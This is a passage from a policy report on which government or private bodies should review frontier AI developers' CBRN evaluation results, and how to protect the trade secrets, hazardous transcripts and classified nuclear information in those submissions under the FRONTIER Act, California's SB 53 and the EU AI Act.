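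CAISI is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The think tank IFP puts the figure at about $15 million by including part of a government loan. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. Even $84 million would not pay for a full CBRN staff, because IFP assumes that agencies such as Homeland Security and Energy would help build the CBRN tests.

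CAISI's influence is harder to judge than its budget. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but its results had little effect on the decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That comparison may be unfair, since CAISI might have reported its findings privately.

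Outsiders have little else to go on, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June, and the Associated Press found in November that it was still not publishing its research. (Its web page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban may have started later or allowed exceptions.)

### The NSA and the nuclear security agency

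The American AI Security Act would give the reviews to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The agency has secure computers, a large cleared workforce and its own intelligence on hostile groups. It is a natural choice for the bill's cyber reviews but an odd one for chemical and biological weapons, because it is not known for expertise in either and would presumably have to borrow the same specialists that CAISI does. Its budget is classified, and it has published no CBRN evaluations of AI models.

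The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is the strongest candidate to review nuclear and radiological results. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* (2024), a national security directive on AI, instructed the NNSA to seek to develop rapid tests of models' nuclear and radiological risks. The tests were to run on both classified and unclassified systems and to use restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, a page on its national security work, the NNSA leads this testing for the whole government, and the department helps coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats.

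The NNSA's best-documented work is with Anthropic. NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

By August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA had also produced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA compiled the list of warning signs around which the classifier was built. The developers then tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, and the NNSA confirmed whether its answers were right. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, which would mean about a dozen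 mistakes on 300 prompts. Anthropic already runs the classifier on real Claude conversations.

The classifier shows that an agency can pass on some of its expertise without explaining it, because a list of warning signs and a set of right-or-wrong verdicts reveal much less than the reasons behind them. A reviewer could likewise return a verdict on a nuclear evaluation without giving its reasons, although the developer would then have to accept a finding it could not examine. The classifier is a safeguard, not a review of test results, so it doesn't show how the NNSA would handle a submission.

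The NNSA has a different problem with independence. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to build AI models with industry. It reports that this work is under way at the NNSA's Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. A laboratory that relies on a company's models for its own research has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

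### Britain, Brussels and the states

UK AISI is better funded than any AI testing office in Washington whose budget is public. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be a little under $90 million, and more than three times its staff. It published results from chemistry and biology tests as early as May 2024. It also has good access to secret information, since its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But it cannot compel developers to submit anything, and a US law could hardly make a foreign government the official recipient of American companies' most dangerous results.

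The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but little weapons expertise of its own. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel of up to 60 outsiders advises the office. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, part of it for CBRN risks. Contractors can supply virologists but are less likely to supply intelligence about hostile groups, which member states' agencies hold and don't share freely.

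California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes, receives the summaries that SB 53 requires. It has begun to hire people who know AI policy, including someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues) concludes that the state has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A state office can read a summary and notice that it is vague, but to judge a full CBRN submission it would have to hire scientists and find a federal agency to sponsor their clearances.

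| Candidate | Weapons knowledge | Skill in testing AI | Classified threat information | Published budget | Main doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with TRAINS | Borrowed from member agencies | Strong | Through member agencies | $10 million a year, plus a loan | White House control; Commerce's duty to promote industry |
| NSA | Probably borrowed | Strong in cyber | Its own | Classified | Same political leadership as AI policy |
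| NNSA | Very strong on nuclear and radiological | Some experience | Its own | None for AI testing alone | Its laboratories' partnerships with AI companies |
| UK AISI | Some in-house | Strong | Through British agencies | About $80–90 million a year | Needs developers' consent |
| AI Office | Mostly contractors | Growing | Little | About €9 million for outside help | Trade pressure from the US government |
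| California's emergency office | Little | New | Needs a federal sponsor | None for AI alone | Local importance of the AI industry |
| Private verifiers | Varies | Strong in some | Little | None | Developers choose and pay them |

Based on the table, the work could be divided by subject, with the NNSA reviewing nuclear and radiological results and CAISI reviewing chemical and biological results with specialists from TRAINS. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI into the Energy Department, according to Transformer. For CBRN, that makes more sense than giving the reviews to the NSA, because the Energy Department already has many of the relevant scientists. A single agency should still receive every submission, since a developer reporting to four agencies would probably send each a slightly different account.

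### Licensing private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July would give the under secretary of commerce for AI security 180 days from enactment to write rules for licensing independent verification organisations. An applicant would submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

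The conflict-of-interest rules would make licence holders report their funding and revenue sources and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. The person in charge of each assessment would sign a statement that the licence holder was qualified and free of conflicts. The licence holder would also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the wording first.

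The bill does not require verifiers to employ a virologist or a weapons chemist, but it provides two ways to bring in such experts. The under secretary would set up procedures for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which could include one on biological weapons. These panels would advise on granting and revoking licences but would not read submissions. A verifier could also subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, so a firm that is good at testing models could hire a biosecurity group for the biology. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the verifier would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

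The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if it broke its other duties under the Act. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. This exception rewards verifiers for finding problems, but it might also encourage them to recommend long lists of corrections in every report to protect their licences.

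Revocation matters because the bill removes most other penalties for careless work. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is defensible, since insurers are unlikely to cover a small firm against a biological attack. But the bill would protect even a grossly negligent verifier.

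The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. Congress would at least learn of a shortage, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on its behalf, to report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

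### Government reviewers or private ones

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argued at an event on 17 November that outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports.

His point about clearances is strongest for nuclear weapons, where a reviewer without access to secrets may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. It is weaker for biology, because much of what a reviewer needs is ordinary laboratory knowledge. SecureBio needed no secrets to find the improvement in o3's virology skills that OpenAI's test format had hidden. Governments can also grant clearances to outsiders. Private contractors run the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, and their employees work with nuclear secrets. But clearing new people takes time, and a verifier that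 started hiring after the law passed might wait many months for its first cleared chemist.

Whether government or private verifiers have more capacity depends on the government body. The NSA is huge, but few of its staff are likely to know how to grow a virus. CAISI has the testing skill, but its budget is smaller than those of many start-ups. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it is hard to recruit expert testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Private verifiers can pay more, and they can grow without waiting for Congress to pass a budget.

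It is probably better for a government body to receive the submissions and make the finding, and to hire private verifiers for the parts they do well, such as rerunning biology exams or checking the elicitation. Government staff would still do the nuclear work and compare the results with intelligence. This loses one advantage of the FRONTIER Act's approach, that several verifiers might try different methods and learn from one another. But it avoids leaving the judgment to a firm the developer chose.

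### How many people the work takes

Suppose 40 submissions arrive in a year and each review lasts 30 days. On average, about 3.3 reviews (40 × 30 ÷ 365) will be open at once. If each review needs four specialists, for example a virologist, a chemist, a model tester and a statistician, the body will need about 13 people working full time. If eight submissions arrive together, it will need 32 people.

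Forty a year is demanding but plausible. CAISI completed 40 evaluations in about 21 months after its first agreements in August 2024, or roughly 23 a year, and a compulsory scheme would cover more developers.

The average is a poor guide to how many people to hire. If submissions arrived randomly and independently, a staff of 12 would have more reviews than it could handle for about 42% of the year. The costs below use IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads.

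| Specialists | Reviews they can run at once | Share of the year with more reviews open | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 42% | $4.2 million |
| 20 | 5 | 12% | $7.0 million |
| 28 | 7 | 2% | $9.8 million |
| 32 | 8 | Under 1% | $11.2 million |

The real shares would be higher because companies tend to release models close together, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. Specialists also take leave and train, so if each spends 80% of the year on reviews, the body would need 16 or 17 of them instead of 13. If the reviewers always used the 30-day extension in the American AI Security Act, the average number of open reviews would double to 6.6, which would require about 26 specialists before allowing for leave and training.

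These specialists are not interchangeable. Eight simultaneous reviews would need eight virologists, unless one virologist covered two. Reviewing a small model like Haiku 5.5, however, would hardly need four people for a month. A sensible plan would be a permanent staff of about 20 and a list of cleared specialists at universities and national laboratories who had agreed in advance to help in busy months. The body would have to pay these outside specialists a retainer, because a scientist with a full teaching schedule can't join a review at a week's notice.

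The highest cost in the table is more than CAISI's annual appropriation, but it is only $280,000 per submission. A developer that has spent $100 million on a training run could easily afford that. Suitable people will probably still be hard to find after the money is available.

### Independence from the companies

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that make them, or at the few organisations that work closely with those companies. *Trust but Verify* shows how small the field is. One of its writers went to California's emergency office, another has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI.

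Banning former company employees would exclude many of the best testers. A narrower rule could instead require reviewers to sell any shares in AI companies and stay out of reviews of a former employer for, say, two years. If 5 of a body's 20 specialists had come from one developer, the other 15 could still review that developer's models.

Kratsios wants people to join CAISI for "tours of duty", so a reviewer's next job matters as much as their previous one. Someone who expects to return to industry in 18 months may not want a reputation for causing delays. The body could bar departing reviewers from working for any company whose submission they had handled in the past year, but each such restriction makes recruitment harder.

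AI companies hire outside virologists and chemists for red teaming. A specialist who helped produce a developer's evidence should not review it. These experts are scarce, so developers could unintentionally leave the receiving body short of reviewers by hiring most of them first.

Verifiers may also depend financially on the developers they review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. The bill's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result covers only the yearly compliance audit, and the under secretary would set the funding rules for verification organisations. Only about five companies would need a verifier. If three verifiers shared them, a verifier could lose half its income by losing one client.

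It would be better for every covered developer to pay a levy into a common fund and for the government to assign the verifier. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees for reviewing their products. The fees pay for many of its reviewers, although critics complain that the agency has come to depend on the industry. The FRONTIER Act includes a fee for large developers, but the fee covers only the cost of running their registration.

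### Independence from politicians

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Post as reporting that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

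Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would lead CAISI in the meantime. It still had no permanent director in November.

Burns had recently worked at Anthropic, so overseeing tests of its models was a real conflict of interest. The usual remedy is recusal from that company's reviews, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tried it. The reports mention concern only about Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI. Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still at CAISI in July. The removal therefore looks more like the result of a dispute with one company than the application of a rule about industry ties, though the motive remains uncertain because the evidence is anonymous accounts of private conversations. A future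 director could reasonably conclude that a finding in favour of a company officials dislike, or against one they favour, would put the director's job at risk.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money, and they may be right, since few officials listened to it before. Reporting this way also makes it easier for someone to change an unwelcome finding before anyone else has read it.

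Choosing the NSA would not avoid this, because the official coordinating AI policy would also have authority over the reviewer. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. He also oversees the NSA.

The White House has less direct influence over private verifiers, but the FRONTIER Act would let the government put pressure on them too. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who could revoke a verifier's licence on the ground that its methods had become obsolete. The field changes so fast that an official could call almost any method obsolete. The expert panels could advise against a revocation but not prevent it.

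Congress could write the receiving body into law, as a bill before the House would do for CAISI, so that a president could not abolish it by memo. Protecting the director's job would be much harder, because the Supreme Court removed most such protections for agency officials in June 2026. Making findings hard to suppress is more promising. The law could require the body to publish a short conclusion on every submission by a fixed date and name the reviewers who agreed and disagreed. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the verifiers' assessment reports. A White House that wanted to suppress a bad result would also have to persuade officials in several states, some of them from the other party, to keep quiet.

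## Protecting trade secrets, hazardous details and classified information

Sending assessment reports to officials in several states makes a bad result harder to suppress, but it creates more copies for someone to steal or leak. A CBRN submission can contain commercial secrets, unclassified hazardous information, and classified information, sometimes on the same page. A rule that protects one of these may not protect the others.

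### What counts as secret, and who decides

In the Failed Protocols submission, three researchers spent 480 hours finding prompts and tools that raised the model's score. A competitor could learn from that work, so it is a commercial secret. The developer owns it, can publish or license it, and can sue anyone who steals it.

If the developer's expert red teaming produces a transcript in which the model solves a problem that would delay a real weapons project, that transcript is hazardous even if it has no commercial value to a competitor. The developer could probably publish it online without breaking any secrecy law. Officials usually couldn't prevent this by classifying the transcript, because the general US classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

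Classified information usually comes from the reviewers. A reviewer with access to intelligence might note that a particular group is trying to acquire the skill the test measures. Only people with a clearance and a need to know could read that note, so the developer might never see the most important part of its own model's review.

| | Commercial secrets | Hazardous information | Classified information |
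|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Prompts and tools that raise scores | A correct answer to a dangerous question | Intelligence on a hostile group's abilities |
| Who decides it is secret | The developer, if a court or regulator agrees | Often nobody | The government |
| Who suffers from a leak | Mainly the developer | The public | The public and intelligence sources |
| Main difficulty | Developers claim too much | Few laws protect it | Few developers can read it |

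Developers have a reason to overuse these confidentiality labels. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can frustrate the EU AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic functions of their systems are proprietary. In a CBRN submission, a developer might call a weak human baseline a trade secret because it is embarrassing.

Legislation sometimes protects trade secrets but not hazardous details. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the largest developers impose security rules on verification organisations only if the rules are "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". A transcript containing dangerous details may not qualify as either, yet the verifier must keep the materials supporting its report for at least five years. The clause on yearly compliance auditors also lists public safety and national security,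 so the omission looks like an oversight. Congress could correct it by adding both grounds to the clause on verification organisations.

### Nuclear information in private hands

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear secrets in their own category, called Restricted Data. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.725.3 Definitions*, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to generate energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category.

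Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret" because its definition does not depend on who produced the data. On this reading, a nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a student worked it out from library books.

The government relied on the doctrine in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources. A judge blocked publication after the government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. Zhang and Henderson think a court could apply the same reasoning to a model that combines public facts into a weapon design. But the government dropped the case a few months later, after other people had published similar material, so no higher court decided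 whether the doctrine is constitutional.

Classification is less automatic than "born secret" suggests. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing, according to eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*. The Energy Department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. A company is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted over a transcript that no official has examined, but it still can't be sure that circulating the transcript is lawful.

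A start-up with no cleared employees might ask its model 50 questions about nuclear weapons and be unable to tell which answers are right. A weapons scientist with clearance could tell, but must not reveal classified information by marking the answers. The Energy Department also forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether a suspected secret in the open literature is accurate. If the start-up sends the answers to the government, officials might decide that some are Restricted Data. The start-up would then have classified material on ordinary computers, and might have to surrender the evidence behind its release decision.

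An honest submission to the right agency is unlikely to be a crime, since the Atomic Energy Act punishes communicating Restricted Data only when the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. But a cautious lawyer could easily advise a start-up not to test its models for nuclear risks at all.

The simplest solution is to test the model where the secrets are already kept, as the NNSA did with Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment. The dangerous answers then exist only on government computers, and the developer receives a conclusion that people without a security clearance may read.

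Anthropic explains that, for the nuclear classifier that followed, the NNSA wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. The classifier raised no false alarms in preliminary testing, but in real use it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. An uncleared developer also cannot know which dangerous subjects such a list leaves out.

Smaller developers have no obvious way to arrange a similar test. Zhang and Henderson say that informal conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies, but that others need a clear process. Private firms can apply for permits to see Restricted Data under the rules in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 725*, but they would need secure premises and cleared staff. It would be more practical to let every covered developer book a test with the NNSA and to state in law that submitting nuclear results in good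 faith is not an offence.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone could extract nuclear secrets from a model's weights, the weights might be Restricted Data. No court has considered this. Open-weight developers have the greatest need for a check for such secrets, because they would much rather learn of the problem before publishing the weights.

The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for developers to submit classified information. Its only provision on classified material lets the commerce secretary add a classified annex to notices to Congress about emergency orders.

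### Transfer, access and reading rooms

Encryption protects a submission in transit, but the receiving body then has to open the files, so hazardous parts should go to computers with no internet connection. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary of commerce for AI security to write rules for a "secure method" of submitting verifiers' reports and other sensitive information, but sets no minimum standard.

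Limiting the sensitive information that authorities collect is easier than securing more of it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the main clause on confidentiality, allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. It requires them to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete the data when they no longer need it. Recital 167 extends the duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act, which should include outside experts.

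Limiting the number of readers can greatly reduce the risk of a leak, even when each one is unlikely to leak. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 20 readers and about 18% with 200.

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both apply a need-to-know rule, but only to some documents. SB 53 applies it to reports on internal use, and the FRONTIER Act applies it to those reports and to incident reports. The FRONTIER Act does not apply it to the unredacted copies of public reports that developers must send to the under secretary, although the redacted passages are likely to be the most dangerous.

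Reviewers can read the most sensitive material at the developer's premises. Standard agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency have long allowed a state to have nuclear inspectors examine especially sensitive plant designs on site instead of sending copies, provided that the designs stay available for later checks.

The FRONTIER Act lets large developers require on-premises review by their compliance auditors and restrict note-taking, copying and removal of documents. It does not require these restrictions to be reasonable. An auditor who reads 300 transcripts in two days without taking notes can't check a doubtful answer with a colleague, and will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

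A better arrangement would let reviewers take notes but keep the notes in a safe on the premises. The developer should also calculate a hash of the full set of transcripts when the test ends and send it to the receiving body. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the files, and it reveals almost nothing about their contents. A reviewer could later recalculate it to confirm that the transcripts in the reading room were the ones the developer had when the test ended. This wouldn't catch a developer that altered the files before calculating the hash.

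Splitting the report reduces exposure further, because a virologist needs to see the model's answers but a statistician needs only the scores. The developer could send scores and methods to the receiving body, keep dangerous answers in the reading room, and have the NNSA hold any nuclear information. However, someone must be able to see all the parts, or contradictions between them could go unnoticed.

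### Redaction and the right to challenge it

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the full text for five years but does not have to send it to the state, so an official who suspects an improper redaction would have to investigate to confirm it.

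Under the FRONTIER Act, the unredacted copy goes to the Commerce Department, a step that California left out. But the bill also makes redaction easier. A developer may redact to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover much of what a report says about safeguards, and the bill doesn't limit redactions to what is necessary.

The FRONTIER Act sets stricter rules for redacting reports by verification organisations. The public version may omit material only as far as "reasonably necessary". The attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask the under secretary to review a redaction. The under secretary then has 30 days to decide, after reading the full text, in private if necessary. No such procedure exists for a developer's own report, and members of the public can't request a review of either kind of report.

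The clauses on compliance audits contradict each other. One gives the under secretary access only to a redacted audit report, while the general clause on redactions seems to require an unredacted copy.

A useful explanation of a redaction lets readers judge whether the missing material could change the conclusion. For example, "We removed 14 answers because each contains a working solution; the scores include them" is more useful than "Removed for security reasons." The bill allows rules on how developers justify redactions, so the under secretary could require the fuller kind of explanation.

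European law may offer a stronger check on companies' secrecy claims. Margoni and King (2026) write in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure. They argue that companies should have to prove their claims to an authority, which would rule on them, record its reasons and keep disclosure as full as possible.

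One model for handling trade secrecy claims is *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. A phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the credit agency would not fully explain the assessment. The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

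The case concerned a person's right to information about a decision that affected her. Nobody has a comparable right to read a bioweapons evaluation, and Margoni and King write mainly about summaries of training data. Their procedure would still suit CBRN reports, because it takes the final decision on secrecy away from the company without making everything public.

### Freedom-of-information laws and leaks

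A submission to a government office may become a public record that anyone can request. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it has no such clause for the unredacted copies, incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers submit. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information. That exemption would probably cover a developer's prompts, but it is less certain to cover a hazardous answer with no commercial value.

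Even the exemption the FRONTIER Act does contain may be defective. Since 2009, a new law that relies on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for material protected by other statutes has had to cite the paragraph containing that exemption. The bill cites only the section as a whole. A court might overlook the mistake, but Congress could easily avoid the question by citing the paragraph.

The exemption applies only to the federal law, so someone could still use a state's public-records law to obtain a report sent to that state's attorney general, unless the state had an exemption too. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and whistleblowers' reports from California's records law.

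Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 sets a penalty for a reviewer who leaks. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, a government employee who discloses a company's secrets can go to prison for up to a year, and people who leak Restricted Data face much longer sentences. A private verifier's employee who leaked a hazardous transcript might face only dismissal and a lawsuit. Congress should make it an offence to knowingly pass such material to an unauthorised person. The law should exempt employees who take evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or a congressional committee, because otherwise a company or agency could use it to silence them.

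| Measure | FRONTIER Act, July text | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | Redacted, with reasons | Redacted, with reasons | The Act itself requires no public CBRN report |
| Full text | Copy to the under secretary; developer keeps the redacted material for five years | Developer keeps it for five years | AI Office can demand documents |
| Challenge to redactions | Officials only, for verifiers' reports | No special procedure | No special procedure; Margoni and King favour a decision by an authority |
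| Limits on access | Need to know, for incident and internal-use reports | Need to know, for internal-use reports | General duty of confidentiality |
| Public-records exemption | Verifiers' reports and supporting materials | Incident, internal-use and whistleblowers' reports | General EU exceptions for commercial interests and public security |
| Penalty for leaks | None of its own | None of its own | Depends on staff rules and other laws |

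### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has required industry declarations since 1997. Companies that make, process or use certain chemicals above set amounts report to their governments. The governments send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit some of the plants.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to this information. Governments choose a level of protection for what they submit. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and a plant can shield sensitive equipment if it shows compliance in another way. Inspectors can also analyse samples with software in a "blinded" mode, which compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so they don't learn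 what else the plant makes.

The confidentiality system of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has lasted through thousands of industry inspections, partly because the chemical industry was involved early in writing the rules. Its best-known leak, in 2019, exposed internal documents about an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma rather than trade secrets. Defenders of the leak said the OPCW had suppressed dissent among its own experts, which the organisation denied. Confidentiality rules for AI reviews would face the same problem if a reviewer disagreed with a published finding and could not lawfully explain why.

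Negotiators tried and failed to give the Biological Weapons Convention a similar system. The 2001 draft protocol combined annual declarations with visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. American drug companies had opposed routine visits. Supporters, including European governments, thought imperfect inspections would still make cheating harder. The negotiations collapsed, and more than 20 years later the convention still had no body to verify compliance.

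The difference arose partly because chemical weapons programmes usually need large amounts of identifiable material, so an inspector can ask a narrow question and get a useful answer. A biological programme can start from a tiny culture and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, so inspectors would have needed to see much more, including valuable microbial strains, and would have learned less.

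CBRN evaluations share features with both. An automated exam suits the blinded method because the receiving body could run its secret questions on the developer's model inside a sealed computer that released only the scores. This would keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the reviewers. Expert red teaming is more like a biological inspection, because reviewers can't assess the quality of a model's help without reading it. But reviewers can repeat the same test on a model, which they can't do at a factory.

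From 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security required plants holding dangerous chemicals to submit security assessments and plans. This information was hazardous but not classified, so the department created a special category for it, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Only people with a need to know could see it, and in most cases they had to complete training first. It was exempt from public-records laws, and the department could impose penalties for leaks. This is the closest existing model for protecting dangerous AI transcripts, because it does not depend on trade secrecy or classification.

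Its results were mixed. In 2013 a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The plant had reported its large stock of ammonium nitrate to a state agency but had never made the required report to Homeland Security, which apparently had not compared its records with the state's. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found that most of the local emergency planners it contacted lacked access to the programme's data on nearby plants, so the rules protected the details but did not always get them to people who would have to respond to a disaster. Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023.

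### When disclosure takes a company's property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can count as property. Two court cases, one about pesticides and one about tobacco, suggest how much disclosure a law can require.

Monsanto had registered its pesticides by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data that it said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress let the agency publish much of this kind of data and, subject to time limits and compensation, use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

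| Date of submission | What the law promised | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | A taking if the EPA broke that promise and Monsanto lost value |
| After 30 September 1978 | Open warning of later use and publication | No taking |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether registration was worth the loss of secrecy. Even for the middle period, its remedy was compensation, so it could not block the law.

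In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down part of a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. Officials could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. The companies objected mainly to publication, which would have destroyed the value of their recipes.

Massachusetts argued that, like Monsanto after 1978, the companies knew the terms. The lead opinion disagreed, reasoning that permission to keep selling a lawful product was not a benefit the state could trade for the companies' secrets. It also expressed doubt that publishing complete recipes would do much for public health. The judges who agreed on the result did not all adopt this reasoning, so the case is a weaker guide than *Monsanto*.

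Neither ruling helps developers much against confidential review by a government body. Requiring them to publish commercial secrets would be legally riskier, as would requiring them to share secrets with competitors, which Kolt and colleagues proposed for some test results. Developers would cite *Reilly* and argue that AI models are lawful products too. The government could respond with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court distinguished raisins from the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A model that might help someone make a weapon seems closer to the pesticides. Separately, companies might challenge compulsory publication as compelled speech.

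*Monsanto* also means that Congress might owe compensation if it promised to keep whole submissions confidential and then published conclusions from those already filed. The law should therefore state from the start that conclusions, margins of error and the existence of disagreements will be public.

### Whether the review rules can be secret too

Officials have withheld both the White House's framework for testing frontier models and the test results. CBS News reported in September that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to the White House asking for the framework's release. Tim Harper of the group said the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law on these issues, and described a broader lack of transparency in the administration.

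Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. If they published the test questions, developers could train models to pass. A detailed list of the answers officials fear would show hostile groups where to look. The White House could also say that the framework interprets no law and imposes no duty, since it is formally voluntary.

None of this justifies withholding the whole document. The definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the procedure for disputing a finding would not help anyone make a weapon. The chemical-plant programme published a list of more than 300 chemicals, with the quantities that triggered a report, while keeping each plant's vulnerabilities confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals are also public. If the rules are secret, companies outside the small group that officials have briefed can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell whether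 officials favour some companies when applying them.

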